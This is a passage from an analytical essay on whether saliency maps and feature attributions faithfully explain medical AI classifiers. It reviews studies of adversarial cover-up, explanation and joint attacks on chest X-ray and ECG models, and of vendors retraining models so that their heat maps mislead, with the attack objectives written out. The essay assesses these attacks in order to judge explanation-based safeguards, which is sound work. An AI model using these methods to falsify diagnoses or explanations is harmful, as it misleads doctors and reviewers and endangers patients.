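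Newer architectures have not closed the gap. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, ran Grad-CAM on 520 findings from the CheXpert benchmark. The brightest point fell inside the outline in 57.5 per cent of cases for a 121-layer convolutional network and 38.1 per cent for a vision transformer, a newer type of network that cuts the image into patches and computes how much weight each patch should give to the others. Radiologists scored 88.8 per cent. The transformer scored low partly because Grad-CAM is poorly suited to it. Larger models do not reliably produce better-localised explanations either (*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, 2026).

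Three-dimensional scans are harder still. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps of a convolutional network without knowing which model had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none highlighted the lesion's core. The attention maps of the study's own transformer did better, but this test too measured only whether the maps highlighted the right location.

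### Why marking the lesion is not enough

All of these scores measure localisation, which is how well a map's bright area matches where an expert sees disease. A high score is evidence of faithfulness only if the model relies on the disease, and whether it does is what the doctor wants to find out.

XRAI's maps matched the disease best but changed little when everything the network had learned was erased. A faithful map can also score badly. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that much of a chest tube may lie outside the outlined area, so a faithful map of a network that relied on tubes would get a low score. A developer who rejected that map for one that marked the lung would lose the evidence that the network relied on tubes.

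Low localisation scores therefore do not show whether the model or the map is at fault, as Saporta and colleagues concede. Their networks recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, yet the brightest point of the map landed on the device only 35.5 per cent of the time. The networks may have used the devices while Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong place, or they may have used some other sign that the patient was seriously ill. Comparing the map with the outline can't distinguish between these explanations. For the same reason, training a model to produce maps that match the outlines need not make the maps better reflect what the model uses, a point that *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) makes in its title.

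Researchers outside radiology also conflate the two ideas. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a systematic review, found that many studies of voice-based diagnosis interpret explanations from a few examples without statistical analysis. Some studies check the explanations against medical knowledge. The review warns that this may lead researchers to accept explanations that match their expectations and overlook those that don't.

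One way around this problem is to test the explanation method on a model whose rule the tester already knows. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations, describes a "white box check" in which the tester explains a readable model, such as a decision tree, and compares the explanation with the tree. In *When Explanations Lie*, a teaching notebook, medical imaging students plant an artificial marker in pneumonia X-rays and measure how much of each explanation map falls on it. These tests provide a known right answer, but a method that succeeds on a small tree or a planted marker may still fail on a deep network with subtler cues.

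### Hiding parts of the image

A more direct test of faithfulness is to hide part of the image and see whether the output changes. If a map marks a region as important, covering that region should lower the model's score. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

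Testing an explanation by removing the regions it highlights requires putting something in their place, and the faithfulness score depends partly on what that is. A grey square on a breast scan looks like nothing in the training data, so the model's output score may drop because of the square rather than because of what it covers. Some researchers have retrained the model on images with the highlighted regions removed, and in one such benchmark several explanation methods ranked pixels hardly better than chance. Others fill the gap with more realistic values. Testers can also make a vision transformer ignore chosen patches altogether, but *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* notes that medical imaging researchers do not yet commonly do this.

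Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, used the hiding test on medical vision-language models, which take a scan and a question and write an answer. Developers often explain these answers with a heat map of attention, the weight the model gives each image patch as it computes its next word. The researchers divided each X-ray into a 16 by 16 grid, covered the 256 patches one at a time and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer shifted. They compared these shifts with the attention map.

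For three versions of MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, the correlation between the attention an image patch received and its actual influence was between −0.05 and −0.17, so the patches with the most attention were, if anything, slightly less influential than the others. On a second dataset the correlation was about +0.06. These correlations are so close to zero that the attention heat maps carry almost no information about which patches mattered. Another model, LLaVA-Rad, had a correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer 99.1 per cent of the time when it had only the text of the question, so its heat maps showed attention to an image it barely used.

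Sadanandan and Behzadan also report that no method placed more than 22 per cent of a vision-language model's map inside the radiologists' outlines. That figure means less than it seems to, because one of the two ordinary X-ray classifiers they used as controls managed only 20.9 per cent with Grad-CAM. The controls' maps did beat shuffled maps on every localisation measure, but there is weaker evidence that they show which parts of an image influenced the classifier. When the classifier that managed 20.9 per cent was shown an image piece by piece in the order its map suggested, it scored 0.690, against 0.666 for a random order. This difference is statistically solid but small. The vision-language models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the findings may not apply to the largest current systems.

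### Lists of important features

Feature lists for health records avoid some of these problems because their inputs, such as blood values, have names, unlike pixels. But they can still attribute a prediction to the wrong input. Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who uses SHAP on a table of correlated features disclose that this is a known cause of failure.

An invented example shows how it happens. Two blood values, creatinine and urea, both rise when the kidneys fail. Suppose that they always rise together, that a model reads only creatinine, and that its output equals the creatinine value, scaled so that the average patient has 0 and this patient has 1. SHAP has to decide what to assume about creatinine when it knows only urea. If it fills in creatinine from the average patient, urea gets no credit, which is correct, but the calculation uses patients with high urea and normal creatinine,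 who do not exist here. If it instead infers creatinine from urea, then knowing either value already gives an output of 1. Whichever value comes first gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_{\text{creatinine}} = \phi_{\text{urea}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

So urea gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. A doctor who knew that this patient's urea was high only because of dehydration might then distrust a sound prediction. The version of the explanation method that fills in average values gives the right answer in this simple model, but on an opaque model it depends on outputs for combinations of values unlike those in the data.

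### Whether a map can flag a wrong decision

An imperfect map could still be useful if it looked different when the model was wrong. To test this, Chapagai and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and ran both on 25,554 test images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. This gave 303,768 decisions per model, each about one finding in one image. The models' positive findings were wrong 47 to 66 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the site, so there were many errors to detect.

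Both networks passed the scrambling test, so their maps depended on what they had learned. The team summarised each map as a ratio, dividing the share of its colour inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies. If the chest fills half the image and contains 80 per cent of the colour, the ratio is 1.6. They used AUROC to measure how well this ratio separated correct reports from wrong ones. At the NIH, the ratio for the convolutional network's maps scored 0.484, no better than guesswork. The model's confidence, measured as the distance between its output and the decision threshold, scored 0.646. In Hanoi the ratio did better, at 0.618, but confidence reached 0.685.

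Adding the maps to an error detector based on confidence did not help and sometimes hurt. Reports with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the NIH but more often right in Hanoi. A detector tuned at the NIH therefore wrongly counted concentrated maps as a sign of error in Hanoi. If doctors in Hanoi had kept only the half of the convolutional network's reports with the highest confidence, the share of false reports would have fallen from 56.6 to 42.1 per cent. Keeping the half with the most concentrated maps would have lowered it only to 50.3 per cent.

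A little algebra shows why maps of this kind can't serve as a second opinion. Many convolutional networks, CheXNet among them, compute their final score by averaging each feature map over its $Z$ cells and adding up the averages with weights $w_k$. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ in one cell, and $b$ is a constant, then

$$S_c = b + \sum_k w_k \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = b + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}, \qquad M_{ij} = \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$$

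The grid $M$ is the class activation map, the picture that CheXNet shows the doctor. The score is the average of $M$ plus a constant, so a mistake in the feature maps affects both the score and the picture.

The study offers limited support for the safeguard argument because it summarizes each map only by how much of it lies within the chest. A radiologist might notice something more specific, such as a bright patch on a tube, but the team did not test whether people reading the maps would do better than this measure.

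### One patient or many

According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current methods can help people understand a model's general behaviour but cannot help explain a single decision. A doctor with one patient and one heat map often cannot tell whether the explanation makes sense, and falls back on unjustified intuition.

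The chest tube in CheXNet's heat map posed this problem, and *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes it for skin images. A dermatologist who finds a real sign of melanoma in the highlighted area will assume that the model used it, even if the area also contains a ruler or a surgeon's ink mark. The doctor finds this reason convincing because they supplied it themselves.

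Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to images. If an explanation of a health record singles out body mass index and glucose, a doctor may be able to judge whether that is sensible. They add that doctors already weigh conflicting test results, so an explanation would be one uncertain piece of evidence among several. This reply addresses the problem of meaning but not faithfulness. In the kidney example, the doctor understands what urea is, but the list is still wrong about the model.

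Their case for developers is stronger. Someone who examines explanations across thousands of patients can look for patterns, discard a clinically implausible model before it reaches a trial, and check each suspicion by experiment. DeGrave and colleagues did this with the laterality markers. They tested the markers' effect by swapping them, so their conclusion didn't depend on the map. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey, likewise recommends using explanations to find a model's faults, which it says neuroimaging researchers have largely overlooked, and considers them unreliable as grounds for individual decisions.

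Hospitals might also monitor explanations in aggregate after installing a model. Chapagai and colleagues found that the convolutional network's maps were less concentrated on the chest at Stanford than at the NIH for five of the six findings they could compare. A monitoring system could detect such a change without needing any diagnoses. For the transformer, however, the maps became more concentrated in some cases and less in others, and a shift did not indicate whether the decisions had become less reliable.

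Checking more maps also doesn't make an unfaithful method reliable. Averaging over many patients reduces random errors, but a method that traces edges will trace them in every scan. A developer who checked ten thousand such maps would find the ribs and heart highlighted throughout, and might conclude that the model had learned anatomy.

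## Altering a scan or signal so that explanation and prediction come apart

Premise 2 of the safeguard argument is that an explanation still shows what drove the output after someone has altered the input. Finlayson and colleagues imagined attackers who wanted only to control the prediction. An attacker who expects a doctor or an insurer's reviewer to look at a heat map has a reason to control that too, and researchers have shown since 2017 that this is often possible.

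### Three aims

Let $x$ be the original scan or signal and $x'$ the altered one. The model's output is $f(x)$, the diagnosis it assigns is $\hat{y}(x)$, and the explanation is $h(x)$, a list of scores with one for each pixel or time point. $D$ measures how far two explanations differ. Whatever the aim, the attacker keeps the alteration small:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The left side is the largest change to any single pixel or time point. The attacker sets the limit $\varepsilon$ low enough that people should not notice the change.

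An explanation attack changes the explanation and keeps the prediction:

$$\max_{x'} \; D\big(h(x'),\, h(x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \approx f(x), \;\; \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The attacker searches altered scans that look the same as the original and get nearly the same output, and picks the one whose explanation map differs most from the original map. An attacker who wants a particular map $h^t$ instead minimises $D(h(x'), h^t)$, the difference between the altered scan's map and $h^t$. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy. The model could correctly classify the tissue as malignant while the altered map leads the doctor to biopsy the wrong place.

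A cover-up attack changes the prediction and keeps the explanation:

$$\min_{x'} \; D\big(h(x'),\, h(x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{y}(x') = y', \;\; \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $y'$ is the diagnosis that the attacker wants, and the map should look as if nothing had happened.

In a joint attack, the attacker chooses both:

$$\min_{x'} \; D\big(h(x'),\, A'\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{y}(x') = y', \;\; \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

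The attacker chooses the explanation $A'$, which might highlight the part of a heartbeat where a cardiologist would look for signs of the false diagnosis. If $A'$ is the original explanation, the attack is a cover-up.

Explanation attacks exploit a lack of stability, and cover-ups exploit a lack of sensitivity.

In practice, attackers usually fold the condition on the prediction into the quantity they minimise. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, used this sum for explanation attacks:

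$$\mathcal{L}(x') = \|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma \, \|f(x') - f(x)\|^2$$

The first term is the squared difference between the current explanation map and the target map. The second penalizes changes to the model's output, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this penalty. A program then adjusts the image step by step to lower the sum. Each step uses the gradients of both the model and the explanation, so the method requires white-box access.

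### Why a tiny change can move the map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, first demonstrated an explanation attack. They altered photographs so slightly that they looked the same and kept their labels, but their explanations changed greatly. Explanations that list the training examples behind a prediction could also be changed this way. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) contrasts this with an ordinary attack, which pushes an image across the decision boundary, the border between one label and another in the space of possible images. An explanation attack moves the image along the boundary's contour, so the label stays the same.

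Dombrowski and colleagues showed that the attacker can also choose what the new heat map shows. In one demonstration, the heat map of an altered picture spelled out a sentence stating that the explanation had been manipulated. They attacked 100 photographs for each of six explanation methods, including plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. The network's predicted labels all stayed the same, and the median change in its output was about a thousandth. Results were comparable for a 121-layer network of the same type as CheXNet.

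The attack works because a gradient map records slopes, and a slope can swing widely while the output barely moves. Take a model with two inputs:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + e \sin\!\left(\frac{x_2}{e^2}\right), \qquad e = 0.01$$

The second term is a ripple that never adds or subtracts more than 0.01, so for practical purposes the output is just $x_1$. The slopes are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = 1, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2} = \frac{1}{e}\cos\!\left(\frac{x_2}{e^2}\right)$$

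At $x_2 = 0$ the slope in $x_2$ is 100, so a gradient map shows $x_2$ as 100 times as important as $x_1$. If $x_2$ moves to 0.000157, a quarter of the way through one ripple, the output rises by 0.01 and the slope in $x_2$ falls to 0, so the map shows only $x_1$ as important. An attacker could keep the output unchanged by also lowering $x_1$ by 0.01.

Integrated Gradients would do better on this model, crediting $x_2$ with at most 0.01. But Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated Integrated Gradients maps of real networks too, so averaging slopes along a path doesn't always prevent manipulation.

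Their explanation of the weakness is geometric. All the inputs that get the same output form a contour, like a line of equal height on a hiking map, and the gradient always points at right angles to it. Where the contour bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way. On a circle of radius $r$, for instance, a step of length $s$ turns the perpendicular by $s/r$ radians, and $1/r$ is the circle's curvature. For networks built from smooth units, they proved that

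$$\|n(x') - n(x)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}| \; d(x, x')$$

where $n$ is the gradient rescaled to length 1, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature of the contour in the neighbourhood, and $d$ is the length of the shortest route from $x$ to $x'$ along the contour. In the ripple example, the curvature reaches $1/e^3$, or one million. Many image networks use units whose response has a kink at zero, so their contours have kinks too, and at a kink the curvature has no limit. The inequality suggests that a network with gentler contours is harder to attack, which is the idea behind defences that smooth the explanation or retrain the model.

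A cover-up does not need any curvature. Suppose a model simply adds up the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 scan, each with a weight of 0.001 or −0.001. An attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The score then rises by

$$50{,}176 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 0.5$$

which is enough to turn 0.3 into 0.8. The gradient map of this model consists of its weights, so it stays exactly the same. It is also correct before and after the attack. It reports how the score would respond to a change in each pixel, and those responses contain no information about whether somebody has already made the changes.

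### Chest X-rays with the wrong diagnosis or the wrong map

Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, tried both explanation attacks and cover-ups on chest X-rays. They took 191,229 frontal images from CheXpert, kept 202 for testing, and trained two networks to recognise five findings, including an enlarged heart and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). One network had 152 layers and the other used CheXNet's 121-layer design. Both had an average AUROC of 0.88 on unaltered images. The team used seven saliency methods to explain the networks' predictions.

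For the cover-up, the team altered each image to reverse the model's prediction while trying to keep the saliency map unchanged. The AUROC fell from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the network and the saliency method. A result near zero means the model ranked almost every patient with a finding below almost every patient without it. The maps' average similarity to the originals was still 0.76 to 0.88, where 1 means identical. In one example, the model's probability of atelectasis dropped from 67.1 to 2 per cent, but all the maps still highlighted much the same regions.

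For the explanation attack, the team tried to pull each map towards a square in the top right corner of the image while leaving the prediction alone. The AUROC stayed at 0.88 throughout. Similarity to the original map fell to between 0.32 and 0.54, and similarity to the square reached 0.65 to 0.94. The results for the 121-layer network were as follows:

| Saliency method | Cover-up: AUROC (0.88 before) | Cover-up: similarity to original map | Explanation attack: similarity to original map | Explanation attack: similarity to corner square |
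|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × image | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| XRAI | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image. It did not prevent either attack here.

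A similarity of 0.76 would be unimpressive if any two chest X-rays had maps that similar, and Arun and colleagues' work suggests that maps of different patients can look alike. But the explanation attack took the same measure as low as 0.32, so the maps in the cover-up changed little by comparison. Grad-CAM had passed the scrambling tests but was still vulnerable to an altered input. The explanation attack was less successful at steering Grad-CAM's map into the corner than the other maps, but it moved Grad-CAM's map furthest from the original.

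Zhang and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a network that classified brain tumours in 7,022 MRI images. They also warn that several saliency methods can agree and all be wrong about the model, so displaying a second heat map isn't enough to protect a hospital.

They propose a single figure, the prediction-saliency correlation, to summarise how well a map tracks the model. For image $i$, let $\Delta p_i$ be how far the alteration moved the prediction and $\Delta m_i$ how far it moved the map. Both are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which measure the distance between two distributions. The coefficient is the ordinary Pearson correlation between them:

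$$\text{PSC} = \text{corr}(\Delta p_i, \Delta m_i)$$

A value of 1 would mean that maps and predictions change together, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated. The team regards values above 0.5 as high. No method exceeded 0.26 in the cover-up or 0.13 in the explanation attack.

These low correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. A cover-up keeps the map nearly constant and an explanation attack keeps the prediction nearly constant, so in each case one of the two quantities has little variation left to correlate with the other. The AUROC and similarity figures are better evidence. They also describe a worst case, because a program searched for alterations that would change either the map or the prediction without changing the other. Random changes of the same size would probably have much less effect.

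In these experiments, the team had the parameters of the models they attacked. They didn't have the parameters of a commercial vendor's research prototype, so they computed cover-up alterations on three models of their own and gave the altered images to the prototype. Its average AUROC over four findings fell by 8.6 per cent, and the similarity of its maps stayed above 0.88. The drop is statistically significant but far smaller than the earlier collapse to 0.01. The similarity of the maps is also less worrying here, because a map should change little when the prediction changes little. This shows that alterations can affect a medical model whose parameters the attacker doesn't have, but not that an outsider could control its diagnoses.

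### Could radiologists see the alterations?

Zhang and colleagues showed two radiologists 270 pairs of chest X-rays, each an original and an altered version, and asked them to pick the altered one. The cover-up produced 120 of the pairs and the explanation attack produced the other 150. Both radiologists were co-authors of the study and had first practised on another 150 pairs with the answers marked. The one with two years of experience was right on 63 pairs (23.3 per cent), and the one with fifteen years was right on 121 (44.8 per cent).

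The team concludes that the alterations are hard for experts to spot and that experience may help. But someone who flipped a coin would expect to get 135 pairs right, so both radiologists did worse than chance. The standard deviation for guessing is

$$\sqrt{270 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 8.2$$

The more experienced reader scored 14 pairs below the 135 expected from guessing, a gap of 1.7 standard deviations. Guessing would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten, so the score is consistent with the reader seeing no difference.

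The other reader got 72 fewer pairs right than expected from guessing, a gap of almost nine standard deviations that luck can't plausibly explain. If the reader chose an image every time, reversing all the answers would have given 207 correct, or 77 per cent, so the reader may have noticed a real difference between the images and taken the altered one for the original. Alternatively, the answers may have been recorded wrongly, or the team may have counted skipped pairs as wrong. The score is therefore poor evidence that the alterations are invisible, and the comparison between the readers does not show that experience helps.

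The alterations could well be harder to notice in a hospital than in the study, because a radiologist there sees one scan, without the original beside it, and is looking for disease. But the study's readers saw only the X-rays, not the heat maps, and a map that highlights the empty top corner of a chest X-ray might well make a doctor suspicious. A cover-up avoids this problem because its map looks much as it did before.

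### Choosing the diagnosis and the explanation of an ECG

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, extended joint attacks to time series with a method called TSEF. An ordinary attack makes small changes at nearly every time point, and they prove that, under certain technical conditions, a single step of such an attack spreads importance across the whole signal. The more time points lie outside the region the attacker wants to highlight, the more stray importance accumulates there. A reviewer might notice such a scattered explanation. TSEF avoids this by first finding short, connected stretches of the signal that matter most to both the prediction and the explanation, then strengthening or weakening particular frequencies within them.

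The medical test used 92,511 one-second recordings of heartbeats from 47 people. A classifier labelled each beat as normal or as a block in the left or right bundle branch, the fibres that carry the electrical signal to either side of the heart. Doctors diagnose such a block mainly from the QRS complex, the sharp spike that appears as the main chambers activate. The team therefore used the QRS complex as the explanation that the attack should produce or preserve. They measured success in two ways. One was the share of attacked beats that got the wanted wrong label. The other was the match between the explanation and the QRS complex, as the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is a perfect match. With TIMEX++, a recent explanation method for time series, the results were:

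| Alteration | Share given the wanted wrong label | Match with the QRS complex |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.093 | 0.636 |
| Attack on the prediction only | 0.946 | 0.639 |
| Older joint attack, adapted from images | 0.935 | 0.705 |
| TSEF | 0.951 | 0.713 |

TSEF produced the attacker's chosen diagnosis 95 per cent of the time with an explanation that pointed towards the right part of the heartbeat. However, its explanation match was only 0.008 higher than that of the older joint attack. With TIMEX, the predecessor of TIMEX++, the match was 0.419 for TSEF, 0.396 for the older joint attack and 0.320 for the attack on the prediction alone.

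The most worrying comparison is between random noise and an attack that, unlike TSEF, ignored the explanation. The attack changed about 95 per cent of diagnoses, while the noise rarely changed them, yet the explanation matched the QRS complex as well under the attack as under the noise. A cardiologist who saw the QRS complex highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether tampering had produced the label.

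Results on other signals varied widely. On one artificial dataset, both attacks succeeded about 85 per cent of the time, but the explanation's match with the original was 0.258 under the attack on the prediction alone and 0.845 under TSEF. On recordings of brain activity, TSEF kept the explanation close to the original, with a match of 0.912, but made the classifier miss only about one seizure in five.

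It is also unclear whether the altered heartbeats would pass as genuine. Wang and colleagues let the signal change at each time point by up to a tenth of its full range. For a signal that spans one millivolt, that is 0.1 millivolts, or the height of one small square on standard ECG paper. A cardiologist might notice a change of that size, but the team did not ask any cardiologists to check.

### An attack without access to the model

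*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an explanation attack that needs only the model's predictions and explanations. The attack first finds the label that the model ranks second most likely for the original image. It then takes another image that the model assigns to that label with high confidence, obtains the explanation for that image, and faintly blends its highest-scoring pixels into the original. The alteration takes one step, whereas white-box attacks usually take many.

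They tested it on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, not medical images. The explanation methods were gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP for deep networks. They measured the change in an explanation as the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new scores, divided by the sum of the old scores. With one faint blend, the saliency maps of a vision transformer changed by 57.7 per cent, while the model's confidence changed by less than one percentage point on average.

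The attack should be compared with random noise, which requires no knowledge of the model. Noise of comparable strength changed the transformer's maps by 30.3 per cent, and the attack changed them nearly twice as much. For ResNet-18, a convolutional network, the attack changed the maps by 56.4 per cent and noise by 45.7 per cent. In some settings with the SHAP method, noise changed ResNet-18's explanations more than the attack did. Much of the measured change therefore reflects how fragile the explanations already were.

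The attack also gives the attacker little control, since it disrupts a map without steering it to a chosen place. Pesce and colleagues say that adapting the attack to models that can assign several labels to one image is future work. Many chest X-ray models can do this, including the fourteen-condition version of CheXNet.

### What an attacker would need

Attacks worked best when the attacker had the model's parameters and knew which explanation method the doctor would see. An insider or a vendor may have both, as may an outsider if the hospital uses a publicly downloadable model. Otherwise, an outsider has to compute the attack on a substitute. The prototype experiment suggests that an attack can lose much of its effect this way. Wang and colleagues found the same on artificial signals when they computed TSEF's alterations on one pair of classifier and explanation method and tested them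 on another. The attack still produced the intended wrong label about two-thirds of the time, but the match with the intended explanation fell to between 0.36 and 0.42, roughly half its value with full access. Control over the explanation seems to transfer less well than control over the diagnosis.

TSEF also needs an explanation method with usable gradients. An attacker would need a different approach for LIME and the general version of SHAP, which only query the model, and for the written explanations of medical language models.

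Even attackers with full access to a model do not always succeed. Repetto and colleagues ran explanation attacks on images of skin lesions, retinas and children's chests, using eight networks and ten explanation methods. Their attack changed each pixel by at most two grey levels out of 255 to lower the scores of the pixels that the original explanation map ranked highest. For a 121-layer network on chest X-rays, the similarity between the old and new maps was 0.32 with plain gradients but 0.74 with SmoothGrad. With AttnLRP, a method designed for transformers, the similarity on retinal scans never fell below 0.96. A different attack might still succeed against AttnLRP, but the results show that vulnerability depends heavily on the combination of model, method and data.

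### Compression, resizing and ordinary noise

An alteration of two grey levels might be lost as the scan passes through a hospital's computers. Lossy compression discards faint, fine-grained detail, and many of these alterations consist of such detail. The model's own software also shrinks the scan, often from a few thousand pixels across to 224, by averaging many pixels into one. An intruder who edits the stored scan therefore has to make a change that remains after averaging. Random-looking speckle would largely cancel out, but a slight change in the brightness of a whole block of pixels would not. An attacker who knew every processing step could in principle allow for it when calculating the alteration, but otherwise would have to guess.

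Repetto and colleagues measured how compression changes the maps of images that have not been attacked, though they did not test whether their attacks survive compression. They used SmoothGrad to explain one 50-layer network's classifications of skin lesions. The new maps had a similarity to the originals of 0.61 after JPEG compression, 0.62 after a reduction in contrast and 0.62 after the deliberate attack. The compression was severe enough to lower the network's accuracy from 0.91 to 0.77, so a hospital's normal settings might change the maps less. The reduction in contrast, however, left accuracy almost unchanged at 0.90. For Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, the similarity was 0.78 after compression, 0.95 after the reduction in contrast and 0.53 after the attack.

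This affects how useful explanations are for detecting tampering. With SmoothGrad on that network, a different scanner setting could just as well explain a changed map, while a large change with Grad-CAM++ would be more suspicious. But a cover-up is designed to leave the map unchanged, so checking for changes would miss the most harmful attack.

### Simpler ways to do harm

Anyone who can alter a stored scan invisibly can usually alter it visibly too. An intruder could swap two patients' images, delete a scan, replace it with a fabricated one or edit the written report. These attacks require no knowledge of neural networks and work whatever model the hospital uses. They can also deceive the radiologist, whereas an invisible alteration deceives only the model. A radiologist who reads the attacked X-ray will still see the enlarged heart. An intruder who wants money can lock the hospital out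 of its files and demand a ransom.

Invisible attacks make more sense for people who are authorized to handle the images and need them to look genuine. The dermatologist in Finlayson and colleagues' example has to submit a photograph of the right patient's mole that would look genuine to a colleague. If the insurer's reviewer also checks the heat map before approving a claim, the dermatologist would want a cover-up, in which the model reports melanoma and the map still lies over the mole. Fewer people have an obvious reason to use an explanation attack, because it leaves the diagnosis unchanged. A competitor might use one to discredit a product, and someone who wanted to hurt a particular patient might use one to misdirect a biopsy, but both would probably find an easier way.

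The risk is therefore greatest where a model's answer triggers a payment or a treatment and no doctor reads the image independently. The reviewer may then have only the explanation to check the answer against, and the person who submits the image has the opportunity and the motive to alter it.

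## Building or retraining a model so that its explanation misleads

A vendor can falsify a model's explanations without altering any patient's data. Premise 3 of the safeguard argument is that an explanation still shows what drove the output when an interested party built or changed the model. Here the manipulation happens when someone trains the model, tunes it for a hospital or decides how to explain it. Most hospitals would check a new model by measuring its accuracy on their own patients, but that would not detect a manipulation that leaves the predictions unchanged.

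### Training the heat map along with the diagnosis

A manipulator can add a second term to the error that a training program minimises as it adjusts a network's weights $w$:

$$L(w) = L_{\text{diagnosis}}(w) + \lambda \, L_{\text{map}}(w)$$

The first term measures how wrong the diagnoses are. The second measures how far the heat maps are from the ones the manipulator wants, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. In a network with millions of weights, many different settings of those weights can give nearly the same diagnoses, and the second term steers training towards one that also produces the desired maps.

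Heo, Joo and Moon introduced this kind of manipulation in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019). They further trained working networks with an extra loss term targeting the explanation. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) reports that this produced structurally different explanations with only a very mild drop in accuracy. The retraining could, for example, move the most relevant pixels to other positions or raise the total relevance of a chosen part of the image. *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (Fang and Choromanska, 2022) notes that it also worked across a whole set of validation images. Someone who retrains the model therefore does the work once, instead of computing a new alteration for each patient's scan.

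A developer may add a term like the second one without bad intentions, for example to train a network to produce maps that match radiologists' outlines.

Testing the explanation method by randomizing the network's weights would probably not expose the manipulation. The false map depends on the trained weights, so randomizing them makes it disappear, and the method passes the test.

### Why accurate predictions leave the explanation free

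Suppose that one corner pixel, $x_2$, is black in every real scan, so that its value is always 0. Another pixel, $x_1$, lies over the lung. Compare two models:

$$g(x) = x_1, \qquad \tilde{g}(x) = x_1 + 100\,x_2$$

The two models give the same output for every patient, because the corner pixel is always 0 and $100 \times 0 = 0$, so no test on real scans can tell them apart. But the gradient with respect to the lung and corner pixels is $(1, 0)$ for the first model and $(1, 100)$ for the second. A gradient map of the second model ranks the corner pixel 100 times higher than the lung pixel, although the corner has never affected a diagnosis. The map correctly shows how the output would change if the corner became brighter. No real scan has a brighter corner, so the training data didn't determine that response and the vendor could choose it.

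Anders and colleagues proved a general version. Let $D$ be the number of pixels and $d$ the number of independent directions in which real scans vary, which is the dimension of the data manifold. For any model $g$ whose slopes are bounded, and any target map $h^t$, there is another model $\tilde{g}$ that gives exactly the same output as $g$ everywhere on the data manifold, and whose gradient map satisfies

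$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(h_{\tilde{g},i}(x) - h^t_i(x)\big)^2 \le \frac{d}{D}$$

for every real scan $x$, once all slopes and target scores have been rescaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The proof splits the gradient in two. Along the manifold, $\tilde{g}$ has to have the same slopes as $g$, so these $d$ components may miss the target, each by at most 1. In the other $D - d$ directions the slopes can take any value without changing an output on real data, so they can match the target exactly. If 224 by 224 scans varied in only 500 independent ways, the average squared error would be at most $500 / 50{,}176$, or about 0.01. The theorem also covers the gradient multiplied by the input, and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes relevance scores back through the network.

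The theorem shows that such a model exists, but it doesn't show that a training program will find it. It also assumes that real scans lie exactly on the manifold, whereas detectors add a little noise to every pixel. If the corner pixel in the example varied by 0.001, the second model's output would vary by 0.1, which a careful comparison might reveal.

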